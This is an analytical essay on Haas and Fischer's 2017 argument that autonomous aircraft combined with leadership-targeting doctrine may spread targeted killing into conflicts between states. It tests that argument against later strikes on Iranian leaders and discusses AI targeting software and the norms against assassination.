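# Haas and Fischer on Autonomous Weapons and the Evolution of Targeted Killing (2017)

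## The article, its authors and its main concepts

Targeted killing is the deliberate killing of a particular person whom a state or group has selected in advance, usually for that person's rank or actions. Since the early 2000s, its best-known form has been the American drone strike on a suspected terrorist. In their article *The evolution of targeted killing practices* (2017), Michael Carl Haas and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argue that autonomous aircraft may lead Western militaries, whose doctrine already favours striking an enemy's leaders, to use targeted killing beyond counter-terrorism, including in conflicts between states. This spread could further weaken long-standing norms on the use of force. Haas and Fischer doubt that international regulation will prevent it, and think senior authorities' insistence on controlling individual strikes may reduce the effect but will not eliminate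 it.

In 2017 Haas and Fischer both worked at the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. Haas was a researcher in its Global Security team and a doctoral student at Kiel University, interested in air and missile power and the management of military crises between states. Fischer was a PhD candidate who studied the strategic effects of new military technology and arms control practice, and she had co-written a handbook chapter on regulating autonomous weapons. Their article appeared that August in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* (volume 38, issue 2, pages 281–306), in a special issue edited by the political scientists Martin Senn and Jodok Troy. Routledge reissued the collection as a book, *The transformation of targeted killing and international order* (2020), with the article as chapter 5. This account of the argument is based on the article's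 abstract, first endnote and reference list and on the editors' summary, because the full text could not be found.

In their introduction to the issue, Senn and Troy (2017) report that Haas and Fischer expect that the new weapons "will lead to" more kinds of targeted killing. In their abstract, Haas and Fischer make a slightly weaker claim, that the combination of weapons and doctrine "may be conducive" to this. It is fairer to test the weaker claim, since it is their own.

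### The editors' question and their triangle

Earlier scholars mostly asked whether targeted killing complied with existing law and morality. Senn and Troy instead ask whether changes in targeted killing are changing the international order. They point to three changes since the turn of the century. More states were carrying out targeted killings, and doing so much more often. Drones let them watch a person for long periods and then strike at little risk to their own side. Governments had also begun to admit to killings they used to deny. Israel first acknowledged the targeted killing of a terrorist in November 2000, and the United States acknowledged a drone strike outside an official war zone in 2002.

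The editors use traffic to distinguish two senses of "order". Cars that cross a junction in a regular pattern show order, while the traffic code that produces this pattern is *an* order. Similarly, the international order consists of the ideas, norms and rules that govern relations between states, together with the regular behaviour that these produce.

Senn and Troy use a triangle of violence, discourse and institutions to explain how such an order lasts or changes. Institutions are the ideas, norms and rules, and they divide violence into legitimate and illegitimate kinds. Violence can in turn strengthen institutions, as when a military coalition restored Kuwait's sovereignty after Iraq had invaded, or change them, as some scholars think repeated attacks on merely emerging threats are doing to the law of self-defence. Discourse is the argument about both violence and institutions. Campaigners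 have persuaded many governments that landmines are illegitimate, which changes the standing of a form of violence. American and British officials have argued that an "imminent" threat should include terrorists who plot in secret, which changes the meaning of a rule.

Change in the triangle can start from within, when rules are vague or conflicting, or from outside, through what the editors call contextual factors. These include new military technology, new perceptions of threat and new strategic thinking, and the editors place Haas and Fischer's article in this category. Other contributors study past arguments, for instance over how American officials reinterpreted the protection of noncombatants, or how the campaign group Human Rights Watch resisted a norm that would permit targeted killing. Haas and Fischer instead forecast the joint effect of a technology and a body of military thought.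 Judged against the triangle, their forecast faces a fairly demanding test. To conclude that the order had changed, one would want to see more than a rise in killings. Governments would also have to justify such killings openly, or other governments stop objecting.

### What counts as a targeted killing

Senn and Troy base their definition of targeted killing on the work of the legal scholar Nils Melzer. They call a killing targeted when the attacker deliberately uses lethal force against one or a few people whom the attacker has singled out for their prominence or culpability and does not hold in custody.

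The killing of Reyaad Khan meets all four conditions. He planned attacks for the Islamic State group, and *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* recounts how Britain killed him in 2015 in its first drone strike outside a military campaign. The senior Russian officers whom Ukrainian forces have hunted with the help of American intelligence also qualify, although they died in an ordinary war and were targeted for their rank. A general killed by a shell that happened to land near him does not qualify, because nobody chose him as a target. Nor does an unnamed infantryman shot in a firefight, because the man who shot him meant to kill but would have shot whoever stood there. Executing a prisoner does not qualify either, because although the state has singled him out and intends his death, it already has him in custody.

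The definition covers killings with poison or a knife as well as with drones, and the killer need not be a state. It also leaves open whether the killing is justified. Senn and Troy address that question separately, judging each act by both law and morality. On the conventional view, killing an enemy commander in wartime without treachery is both legal and moral. Killing a tyrant is illegal but strikes many people as moral. Some just-war theorists hold that killing a general who is defending his country against an aggressor is legal but immoral, because he was fighting for a just cause and had done nothing to forfeit his right to live. Killing a democratic head of state in peacetime is both illegal and immoral, and the editors' example is President Kennedy.

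These grades have shifted over the centuries. In fifteenth- and sixteenth-century Europe, killing foreign leaders was widespread and largely accepted, until a norm against assassination developed alongside state sovereignty. This history is a good reason to keep the definition neutral. Under a neutral definition, killing a terrorist and killing a defence minister count as the same kind of act, so one can ask whether acceptance of the first is spreading to the second.

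### Autonomous weapons, piloted drones and targeting software

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) defines it in nearly these words, as the Pentagon has since 2012. The Pentagon's 2023 revision changed the definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch 2023). The official wording, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers weapons that a supervisor can override, so long as they can attack without further input. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a flying bomb that circles while it looks for a target. According to CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, the Harpy searches a wide area for enemy radars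 and detonates on one without human approval.

A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board, but a distant human operator releases its weapons. The American Predator is one example, and a Predator strike reportedly killed six men in a car in Yemen in November 2002.

In AI-assisted targeting, by contrast, software proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide on and carry out the attack. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* sensibly concludes that autonomy depends on what a military allows a machine to do as well as on what the machine can do. A change of orders could therefore move an Altius from one category to another.

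Haas and Fischer write about aerial weapons, so their argument doesn't cover armed ground robots and boats. Targeted killing, in Senn and Troy's sense, requires someone to choose the victim beforehand. The deaths caused by the Harpy don't meet this definition because it searches for radars, regardless of who is near them. In a targeted killing, an autonomous aircraft's role is therefore limited to finding the chosen person, determining that it has found the right one, and attacking without further approval.

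American policy might not class such an aircraft as autonomous. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only individuals or specific groups that an operator has selected. Under its 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses communications must not attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. An aircraft that lost contact and kept hunting a general whom an officer had selected that morning could arguably comply with this rule. Just Security raises a similar puzzle about a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. For the argument about targeted killing, the label matters less than the fact that no person confirms the target's identity at the moment of attack.

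### Haas's earlier essay

Haas had already set out part of the military background in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay published in the American foreign-policy magazine *The National Interest* on 20 November 2014. He complained that moral and legal objections dominated the debate, often out of "righteous indignation", while hardly anyone had examined the strategic consequences. He wanted to know how autonomous weapons would affect arms races, crises and wars already under way. The essay does not discuss targeted killing.

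Haas thought autonomous weapons were likely to arrive and, in a sense, were not new. The Soviet Union's P-700 Granit anti-ship missile, in service for decades, could find and attack ships using data loaded before launch. Experimental aircraft such as the American X-47B and the European nEUROn suggested that autonomous strike aircraft would follow.

Haas began his reasoning on arms races with air combat. Software can decide faster and more consistently than a pilot, and an aircraft without a pilot is not limited by what a human body can withstand. Such aircraft might make existing fleets outdated, as the battleship *Dreadnought* had done to its predecessors, and rivals would feel pressure to adopt them despite any misgivings. Haas expected the most trouble where two strong rivals, such as the United States and China, acquired them unevenly and needed several rounds of catching up. He also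 conceded that a gradual shift was most likely, with crewed and autonomous aircraft in use side by side for decades, and that its effects were hard to foresee.

In a crisis, autonomous weapons parked on their bases would add little to the ordinary temptation to strike first, unless they become much harder to find and defeat once active. In that case, one side has a reason to destroy them early and the other has a reason to activate them early, and each can see the other's reason. Once the weapons are on patrol, the opponent has to guess how their software will behave as well as what the government intends. It may also suppose that it can shoot down an empty aircraft without starting a war. Borrowing an idea from the strategist Thomas Schelling, Haas wrote that weapons outside anyone's full control might instead frighten both sides into behaving more responsibly.

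The part of the National Interest essay most relevant to the later article concerns escalation. Haas argued that autonomy is most valuable on reconnaissance and strike missions deep inside defended airspace, where the enemy will disrupt communications and the radio signals needed to keep a human in charge could reveal the aircraft's position. An aircraft might be out of contact, at least intermittently, for twelve hours or more, and its commanders could not reliably recall or reprogram it even if the political situation had changed. He noted that submarines pose a similar risk, though not over the enemy's home territory. The aircraft would also have to tell its targets apart while the defender hid, moved and disguised them. China has nuclear and conventional versions of its DF-21 missile within the same organisation, so a raid meant for the conventional ones could look like an attack on its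 nuclear deterrent.

Haas granted that none of these dangers was unique to autonomous weapons and that advocates could argue the weapons strengthen deterrence. He asked for much more study before the experimental aircraft became operational and for governments to seriously explore mutual restraint, but he did not call for a ban. He put the burden of proof on the proponents, especially where nuclear weapons are involved.

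Later developments support Haas's point about defended airspace. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the same reason for wanting autonomous weapons: they could operate where an enemy has degraded or cut communications. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can work where radio control is impossible. This supports what Haas wrote about jamming, but the V2U is not the long-endurance strike aircraft he had in mind, so it is weaker evidence that such a weapon could reach a well-protected leader far behind the front.

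The essay also raises a problem for the article that followed it. A state with modern air defences can shoot down a Predator or cut its link to the operator, so an attacker who wants to kill that state's leaders has a motive to use an autonomous aircraft. But the attacker might be unable to recall the aircraft on the kind of mission where a change of mind matters most. A government could agree to a ceasefire in the afternoon, and its aircraft could still kill the other side's president that night.

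## Why autonomous weapons might spread targeted killing beyond counter-terrorism

The causal argument that Haas and Fischer make breaks down into three premises:

1. Autonomous aircraft can reach people whom remotely piloted drones cannot.
2. Advanced Western militaries already hold doctrines that favour attacking an enemy's leaders.
3. Militaries with both the means and the doctrine become likelier to kill such people in wars between states and in hybrid conflict, which mixes military force with covert or deniable means.

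In their abstract, Haas and Fischer refer only to "novel capabilities". Reach is the most likely candidate, since Haas stressed it in his 2014 essay and it is a main theme of Mayer's *The new killer drones* (2015), which they cite. Reach is separate from doctrine. A military could believe in attacking leaders and have other ways of doing it, in which case targeted killing would spread without autonomous weapons.

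### What the new aircraft could reach

The Predator drone and its successor, the Reaper, have long wings and small engines, which let them circle for hours but also make them slow. Their slowness hardly matters against insurgents, but it makes the drones easy targets for modern air defences. An enemy could also mislead them with false satellite-navigation signals, which a University of Texas team once used to take control of a drone. In 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, cited the drones' weakness against a modern military as a reason to slow the growth of the armed drone fleet.

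Mayer expected the next generation of drones to be fast, stealthy and agile. Haas had pointed out that such an aircraft would have to limit its radio signals. It might therefore store its sensor data instead of transmitting it, and it would make more decisions itself.

The same design lacks much of what made earlier drones good at killing individuals. A Predator crew could watch a house for days and then fire. Mayer doubts that drone strikes became common because they spared pilots, since cruise missiles had long spared them too and pilots faced little danger over Pakistan. He gives more weight to commanders' trust in their intelligence and their ability to watch a target over time. If he is right, an aircraft that flies quickly in and out of defended airspace lacks the Predator's most useful feature. Commanders would have to locate the target through spies, intercepted calls or satellites,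 and could then often use an ordinary missile instead.

Still, a new capability can create demand for its use. Mayer quotes a 2011 British military study, which concluded that the United States would probably not have used force on a similar scale in Pakistan and Yemen without uncrewed aircraft.

### A doctrine that puts leaders at the centre

The best-known theory of leadership targeting comes from *The Enemy as a System* (1995) by John Warden, a US Air Force colonel. He pictured an enemy country as five concentric rings. From the centre outwards, these are the leaders, what he called organic essentials (such as electricity and fuel), infrastructure (such as roads and railways), the population, and the armed forces. According to War on the Rocks, an earlier version of the theory underpinned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. Hayward and Libel, in *Reflections on the Maxwell 'Revolution'*,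 describe that war as the first attempt to use the approach.

Warden started with the leaders, at the centre of his rings, because armies fight when leaders tell them to and only leaders can decide to stop. Aircraft can fly over an army, so an air force can attack the leaders without defeating the army first. It should also hit several rings at once, so that damage accumulates faster than the enemy can repair it. Riggins (1995), in *Out of the Web and into the Revolution*, calls this parallel warfare. If planners cannot reach the leaders, they should choose targets in the other rings that put psychological pressure on the leaders. The goal is paralysis, in which the army may still exist but can no longer act for its government. Warden applied the same rings to a drug cartel, which helps explain how a theory about bombing states could later suit a campaign against terrorists.

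David Deptula, who helped plan the 1991 air campaign, developed the idea in *Effects-Based Operations* (2001). He wanted planners to start with the effect they needed and work back to the force that would produce it. For instance, they don't have to destroy an air-defence headquarters if a single bomb makes its staff stop directing the defence. According to Senn and Troy, effects-based thinking assumes that the enemy is a network and that removing its central nodes will badly weaken it or bring it down.

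Deptula's reasoning doesn't require killing anyone. Cutting a president's communications might have the same effect as killing him, and by Deptula's logic an attacker should choose whichever is easier. The doctrine therefore gives attackers a reason to target leaders, but killing is the easier choice only if they have a dependable way to find and hit one person. This is the strongest argument that doctrine and technology matter more in combination than separately.

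Haas and Fischer think the doctrine had already shaped the Obama administration's targeted killing campaign. In an endnote, they call the campaign "very much in line with" the doctrine, even though White House staff and the CIA had an outsized influence on the process.

They also cite two of the doctrine's harshest critics. One of them, the political scientist Robert Pape, argued in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that bombing makes a government concede when it ruins the government's military strategy. He thought attacks on leaders seldom do this, because leaders are hard to find, their successors often continue the war, and states have backup ways to pass on orders. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft neither killed Saddam Hussein nor cut him off from his army, and Pape credited the outcome to the bombing of Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait.

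The other critic, General James Mattis, headed US Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts for the armed services to use together. In an August 2008 memorandum, he told the command to stop using effects-based operations. Mattis thought the approach required impossible knowledge of the enemy and treated war as far more predictable than it is. He accepted that it could work against closed systems such as power grids. A ruling circle differs from a power grid because it can quickly appoint new members to replace those who are killed.

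Mattis's memorandum weakens the premise about doctrine less than one might expect, because it bound only one command and rejected a method of planning rather than attacks on leaders as such. American forces kept targeting leaders for years afterwards. They perhaps did so more out of habit than because of an official theory, but that is enough to support the argument.

### Does killing leaders work?

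Most of the statistical evidence concerns insurgents and terrorists. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) has the best design. Governments may attack leaders mainly in certain kinds of war, so simply comparing wars with and without such attacks can mislead. Johnston instead compared successful attempts with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides which succeed. He examined 118 attempts from a set of 90 counter-insurgency campaigns. Governments were roughly 30 percentage points more likely to defeat the insurgents after a success than after a failure, and insurgent attacks were more likely to decrease.

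In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Bryan Price followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as a group that did not. The effect halved by the time a group was ten years old and disappeared after about twenty years.

Jenna Jordan reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *When Heads Roll* (2009), a study of 298 cases of leadership targeting between 1945 and 2004. About 53% of the groups that lost leaders collapsed, compared with about 70% of those that did not. Large, old and religious groups were especially durable, which fits Price's finding about age. Governments' choice of targets may explain part of the remaining disagreement. If they target the leaders of the toughest groups, those groups will outlast the others even if the killings hurt them. Johnston's comparison largely rules out this selection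 effect, unlike Jordan's.

These findings don't transfer easily to states. Price attributed his result to the nature of terrorist groups, whose secrecy and dependence on shared values make leaders hard to replace. A state has deputies, ministries and usually a written procedure for succession. It can also retaliate on a scale that no terrorist group can match. The studies also measure whether a group collapsed or lost, sometimes years later, whereas an air force may only want to keep enemy generals from giving orders for a few hours.

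*Hit or Miss?* (2009), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875. Countries were more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. However, foreign air forces made few of those attempts, and a public may react differently when a wartime enemy kills its leader. Senn and Troy list Pape and the RAND analyst Stephen Hosmer among the sceptics of killing state leaders.

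A doctrine can shape what militaries do even if it rarely works. In March 2003 the United States opened its invasion of Iraq with an airstrike meant to kill Saddam Hussein, twelve years after the same idea had failed, but he was not at the site. Such strikes are attractive because a single raid is a small effort compared with the war it might shorten. A leader's death is also visible at once, while it may take months to see that it achieved nothing.

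### One general in three settings

Suppose a government has decided to kill the general who commands a rival's missile forces.

If a state wants to kill a general while he is visiting a weak neighbouring country with no working air defences, a remotely piloted drone suits the purpose well. It can circle for hours until its crew are satisfied that the man in the car is the general, and they can hold fire if a bus pulls up beside him. An autonomous aircraft might need fewer staff and would avoid the satellite link's delay, but the attacker has little reason to prefer it because the crew could no longer check the target just before the strike.

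An ordinary drone would probably not reach a general in his own capital during a war, where radars, missiles and jammers protect him. The attacker could instead use a long-range missile if the general stays in a known building. A strong air force could also destroy the air defences first, after which ordinary drones become useful again. Autonomy helps in a narrower case, where the general keeps moving, the air defences still work, and jamming prevents anyone from steering a weapon after him.

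In a crisis short of war, bombing another state's air defences could start a war, and the pilot of a crewed aircraft might be captured and shown on television. A stealthy, unmarked autonomous aircraft that sends no signals avoids both problems. Mayer expected governments in hybrid conflict to be tempted by unmarked drones because they could disown a failed operation, although his example was sabotage rather than killing. Autonomy adds the most options in this setting, but killing the wrong person would also do the most harm because it could start a war.

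Even so, states can carry out targeted killings without autonomous aircraft. In July 2024, Israel killed the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh with a bomb in the bedroom of a Tehran guesthouse (Euronews, *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack*, 2025).

### Soleimani and the Iranian leadership

The American killing of Qasem Soleimani on 3 January 2020 closely matches the case of the visit to the weak neighbour, although people, not an autonomous weapon, chose the target and fired the missiles. Soleimani commanded the Quds Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and American intelligence had learned of his trip to Iraq. President Trump authorised the attack, and the remote crew of a Reaper drone fired two missiles at Soleimani's vehicle near Baghdad airport, killing him and nine others. Enemark (2023), in *Moralities of Drone Violence*, calls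 it the first use of an armed drone by one state against a senior official of another on a third state's territory. The United States had listed the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation the year before, so it could still describe the killing as counter-terrorism, even though Soleimani was a state's general.

Israel went much further in June 2025, in what the Institute for the Study of War (2025) called a decapitation campaign. Seven months earlier, 120 Israeli intelligence and air force officials had met to draw up more than 250 targets, including military officials, nuclear scientists and missile launchers, according to a Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished. One intelligence officer had to list Iranian generals and where they worked and spent their free time. He said AI helped the Israelis sift the data, Euronews reports.

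The attacks killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, the head of the Revolutionary Guards and nine nuclear scientists, who died almost simultaneously in their homes. Another strike that day killed Fereydoun Abbasi, a former head of Iran's nuclear agency. He had survived a 2010 assassination attempt that used a different weapon and was widely blamed on Israel, according to PBS's *Strike on Iran*.

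Israel dealt with Iran's air defences by attacking them. According to ProPublica, roughly 70 commandos inside Iran used drones and missiles against anti-aircraft batteries and missile launchers. Israel also hit Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, while he was on the move. A former officer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Hajizadeh went from an office to a nearby apartment during the attack and that the Israelis adjusted the strike to follow him (*Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, 2026). Autonomy should have been most useful against a moving commander in a defended capital, yet up-to-date intelligence and a missile that could be redirected in flight were enough.

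On 28 February 2026 Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first hours of a joint war with the United States. Here too, governments chose the victims and aircrews launched the weapons. The CIA had tracked Khamenei for months and learned that he would be at his Tehran compound that morning, when senior officials were due to meet there. The two governments moved their attack from night to morning to catch them, and Israeli fighter jets launched long-range missiles at the compound (Barnes, Bergman and colleagues, *The CIA helped pinpoint a gathering of Iranian leaders. Then Israel struck*). Firstpost quotes the message in which Israel's chief of staff cleared the pilots to strike. Williams (2026), in *'Thought they'd never be caught'*, names the defence minister and the new head of the Revolutionary Guards among the dead.

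By late March, the Israeli military had counted more than 250 other senior officials killed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most of the attacks in this campaign used missiles from jets and drones, which could patrol constantly because Israel and the United States had crippled Iran's air defences at the start.

The results seem to support Warden more over hours than over months. In June 2025 the planners wanted to prevent immediate retaliation. Iran took hours to respond and did so much less effectively than it might have, although this was partly due to the attacks on its launchers. In 2026 Israel also hoped to weaken the regime until it could be toppled. Iran named Khamenei's son as his successor within about a week, and more militant subordinates often replaced the dead. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) describes a state that replaced its leaders quickly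 and kept fighting until a deal in June, which is consistent with Pape's view.

### Software that finds people

AI contributed to these killings, but at an earlier stage than Haas and Fischer had in mind. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer about a classified AI platform that searches hacked camera feeds, payment data and communications for clues to Iranian leaders' movements. American forces reportedly used their own targeting software, Maven, though its exact role is unclear, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). According to Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that a human always made the final decision on what to strike.

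The best-known system of this kind is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. It reportedly analysed data on 2.3 million residents and marked up to 37,000 of them as potential targets. In *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, Faris (2026) classes it as AI-supported targeting because people had to authorise the attacks. But the magazine +972, which revealed the system in 2024, quoted officers who said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack.

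Lavender fits the idea of targeted killing only loosely, because it singled out thousands of individuals, many of them suspected junior fighters. Analysts used to need a great deal of work to find and confirm one target, which limited how many people a military could pursue. In the war against an armed group in Gaza, software made it possible to pursue more. Against a state, Iran, similar methods helped find a few very prominent people. An argument about AI-assisted targeting would therefore fit events since 2017 better than one about autonomous aircraft.

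The role of AI can also be overstated. In the strikes on Iran, Khamenei died at his own compound, where intelligence had placed him in advance, and governments could bomb a known address long before they had machine learning. A war scholar at Newcastle University told Fortune (2026) that without AI the strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible, to do in that way", but he was talking about their speed and scale, and he may well be right about those.

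### Did the practice need autonomous weapons?

By December 2026 targeted killing had spread to conflict between states, much as Haas and Fischer had feared, but no one had yet used autonomous weapons for it. This casts some doubt on their premise that such weapons would help targeted killing spread, since the weapons cannot explain a change that happened before anyone used them this way.

A willingness to attack leaders explains more of this spread. Before the war of June 2025, Israeli officials raised the possibility of striking Khamenei and his closest advisers, but they set it aside because Israel and the United States had agreed to give priority to the nuclear programme. Trump said during the war that the United States knew where Khamenei was and could have killed him. American intelligence improved over the next eight months, but the two governments' decision to kill him was the bigger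 change.

It is harder to say whether they owed that willingness to Warden and Deptula. Israel had spent decades building its own apparatus for assassination, and a security official explained the decision to target Iran's leaders by saying, "There was a need to target them. And we could do it." Ariel Levite, an expert on Israeli security, complained to The Philadelphia Inquirer that Israel had turned an occasional necessity into a strategy. This sounds more like a practice that grew because it succeeded than like officers applying Warden's theory of five rings. The evidence supports the premise that some advanced militaries favour leadership targeting, but it is weaker on where they got the idea, and it comes largely from two close allies fighting a single enemy.

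A weaker version of the premise about technology still holds. Haas and Fischer claimed only that the combination "may be conducive" to more killing, so finding other ways to the same result does not refute them. Few states could copy Israel's method, which required years of espionage, agents inside Iran and an air force able to break the country's defences. Even the United States would struggle to do the same to China. An autonomous aircraft might offer an easier way to reach a target. The clearest evidence for its importance would be a leader killed behind intact air defences by a weapon that nobody was steering, which is not how Soleimani or Khamenei died.

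## Whether the practice would weaken the rules on using force

Haas and Fischer expect that if targeted killing spreads to conflicts between states, crises will be more likely to escalate and long-standing norms on the use of force will weaken further. Only the claim about norms appears in their abstract. The claim about escalation comes from Senn and Troy's summary, which doesn't include the reasoning behind it. Either effect could occur without the other. For example, a secret killing could start a war without changing any norm, or governments could come to accept targeted killings that never lead to war.

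### Why killing leaders might escalate a crisis

A government whose leaders come under attack cannot easily tell a single killing from the start of a war. Warden's theory made leaders the first target of an air campaign, and the United States opened its 2003 invasion of Iraq with a strike on Saddam Hussein. Given this history, a government may treat one missile at its defence minister's house as the first of hundreds. Leaders who expect to die whatever they do also have less reason to hold back. They might let local commanders launch missiles without orders so that the country can retaliate after their deaths, but this makes a mistaken launch more likely. A successful attack may also kill the people who could have agreed to end the fighting.

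Such fears date back at least to the sixteenth century, when the jurist Alberto Gentili warned that rulers who sent assassins would invite their enemies to do the same, as Mathias Großklaus (2018) recounts in *The Intertextuality of Global Norms*. Großklaus also traces the military idea of "decapitation" to theories of nuclear deterrence from the late Cold War. Haas and Fischer's references include a 2016 press report that a South Korean plan to kill Kim Jong-un would probably strengthen North Korea's belief that it needed nuclear weapons.

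Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, also expect autonomous weapons to make escalation more likely, but for a different reason. They borrow a Cold War test from the US Office of Technology Assessment, under which a weapon is destabilising if it gives a government in a crisis more reason to attack before it has gathered reliable information and weighed its options. Their main concern is speed, which Haas also stressed in 2014. Each side feels pressure to remove the human who slows its weapons down. In 2016 Bob Work, the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events moved faster than human reactions. He conceded that a rival more willing to trust machines might make this restraint hard to maintain.

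Speed matters less in targeted killing, where finding a general may take weeks and the attacker seldom gains much by deciding in a fraction of a second. Altmann and Sauer's point about proliferation is more relevant. Autonomy depends largely on software, and they expect that less advanced states, and perhaps non-state groups, could build crude autonomous weapons from available technology. Haas and Fischer concentrate on advanced Western militaries. If many others could also use an unmarked aircraft to kill a president, the victim's government might retaliate against the wrong country.

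*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that autonomous weapons will have a fairly small effect on crises in which each side can badly damage the other. To make a threat convincing, a government will still have to accept some risk to itself, for instance by stationing troops where an attack would kill them. Autonomous weapons would matter more when one state is far stronger, because they would increase its advantage. The argument is about threats rather than killings, but it fits the cases so far, since Soleimani and Khamenei both served a state much weaker than the United States. Two nuclear powers would have a strong reason not to kill each other's leaders, with or without autonomous aircraft.

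The evidence on how drones affect crises is mixed. *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that armed drones could inadvertently contribute to escalation, particularly where relations are already unstable. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Erik Lin-Greenberg distinguishes whether drones make leaders readier to send forces into a crisis from what happens after they do. One episode is mildly reassuring on the second question. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and, as *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* recounts, the United States responded with a cyberattack. No American had died, which made a limited response easier.

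A targeted killing always leaves somebody dead, even if the attacker risked only a machine. After the United States killed Soleimani, Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq. Neither government went much further, and the crisis stopped short of war, but that same night Iran's air defences mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. The killings of 2025 and 2026 are weaker evidence about escalation, because Israel and the United States carried them out as part of wars they had already decided to start.

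### The anti-assassination norm and the UN Charter

The anti-assassination norm is the expectation that states do not kill one another's leaders, above all in peacetime. States have not always held this expectation. According to Großklaus, Venice's official chronicles recorded about 200 political assassinations of foreign leaders between 1415 and 1525. Moral disgust at poison and treachery helped the norm develop, as did fear of the disorder that follows a ruler's death.

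Thomas (2000), in *Norms and Security*, argues that great powers also prohibited assassination out of self-interest, because the ban protected their position against other states and groups and made war and large-scale intervention look legitimate by comparison. If he is right, the norm depends partly on who is best at killing leaders. A weak state can hire a poisoner, but only a few states can build a stealthy aircraft that finds a general behind working air defences. Such an aircraft would give great powers less reason to support the norm, at least until their rivals had one too.

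The norm has some basis in treaties. According to Senn and Troy, a UN convention and the 1963 charter of the Organization of African Unity explicitly prohibit killing high-level representatives of states. The Lieber Institute's *State Practice in Assassination* explains that because nearly all killing in war has a political purpose, lawyers link wartime assassination mainly to treachery, such as gaining a victim's trust in order to kill him. In 1943 American aircraft shot down a plane carrying Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Americans had targeted him personally, but he was an enemy commander and they used no treachery.

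The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force. Article 2(4) prohibits "the threat or use of force" between states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers accept that this right also covers an imminent attack. The Security Council can also authorise force. A missile fired at a general in another country will therefore usually violate Article 2(4), unless the attacker can show that it was defending itself.

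The law on starting a war is separate from the law on fighting one, and a government can exploit that separation. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* describes a "first shot" doctrine, under which any military operation on another state's territory without its consent creates an armed conflict. The law on fighting a war then applies, and it allows enemy commanders to be killed. On this view, a state that kills a general with a missile also starts the conflict that makes him a lawful target. The state must still justify the strike as self-defence, but it avoids the much stricter rules on killing in peacetime.

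### How repeated killings could change a norm

A norm can change when a state breaks it, defends the act in public and meets little resistance, because other states can then cite the act as a precedent. Scholars often use Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's three-stage model of how norms spread. Governments or campaigners first promote a new norm. Once enough states have adopted it, others follow in a "cascade", and eventually everyone takes the norm for granted.

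Kerstin Fisk and Jennifer Ramos, whom Haas and Fischer cite, apply this model to preventive self-defence, meaning force against a threat that is still emerging. They argue that a norm permitting it is slowly replacing the older prohibition. This change would make it much easier to justify killing a state's officials, because the justification would cover any general in a rival's missile programme who might someday order an attack, rather than only the rare one who is about to.

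The killing of terrorists had already followed a similar path. Before September 2001, the United States openly criticised Israel for assassinating Palestinians. Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta describe in *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) how the United States then adopted the practice under the milder name "targeted killing". Officials stretched the meanings of self-defence and imminence, and few governments objected strongly. Ward Thomas warned in 2005 that such policies could spread to the killing of state officials, although he noted that the word "assassination" still carried "a considerable stigma".

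Haas and Fischer cite that essay by Thomas too, and they use their own argument about weapons and doctrine to explain how the spillover might happen. Senn and Troy suggest that the arguments governments use to justify killing terrorists could also contribute to it.

A killing changes a norm most readily if the government responsible admits and defends it. A government that denies a killing implicitly accepts that it was wrong, as the United States did when it plotted in secret against Fidel Castro. This is a difficulty for Haas and Fischer, because the main attraction of autonomous aircraft in a crisis short of war is that the attacker can deny using them. Secret use would make escalation more likely but would probably damage the norm less than an openly acknowledged strike with an ordinary missile.

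### Friction instead of erosion

Großklaus, who also contributed to the special issue, agrees that the taboo on assassination is weakening but disputes when this began and why. In his view, scholars of "norm erosion" study one norm at a time, mostly in cases after September 2001, and so give too much weight to shocks such as terrorist attacks and new drones.

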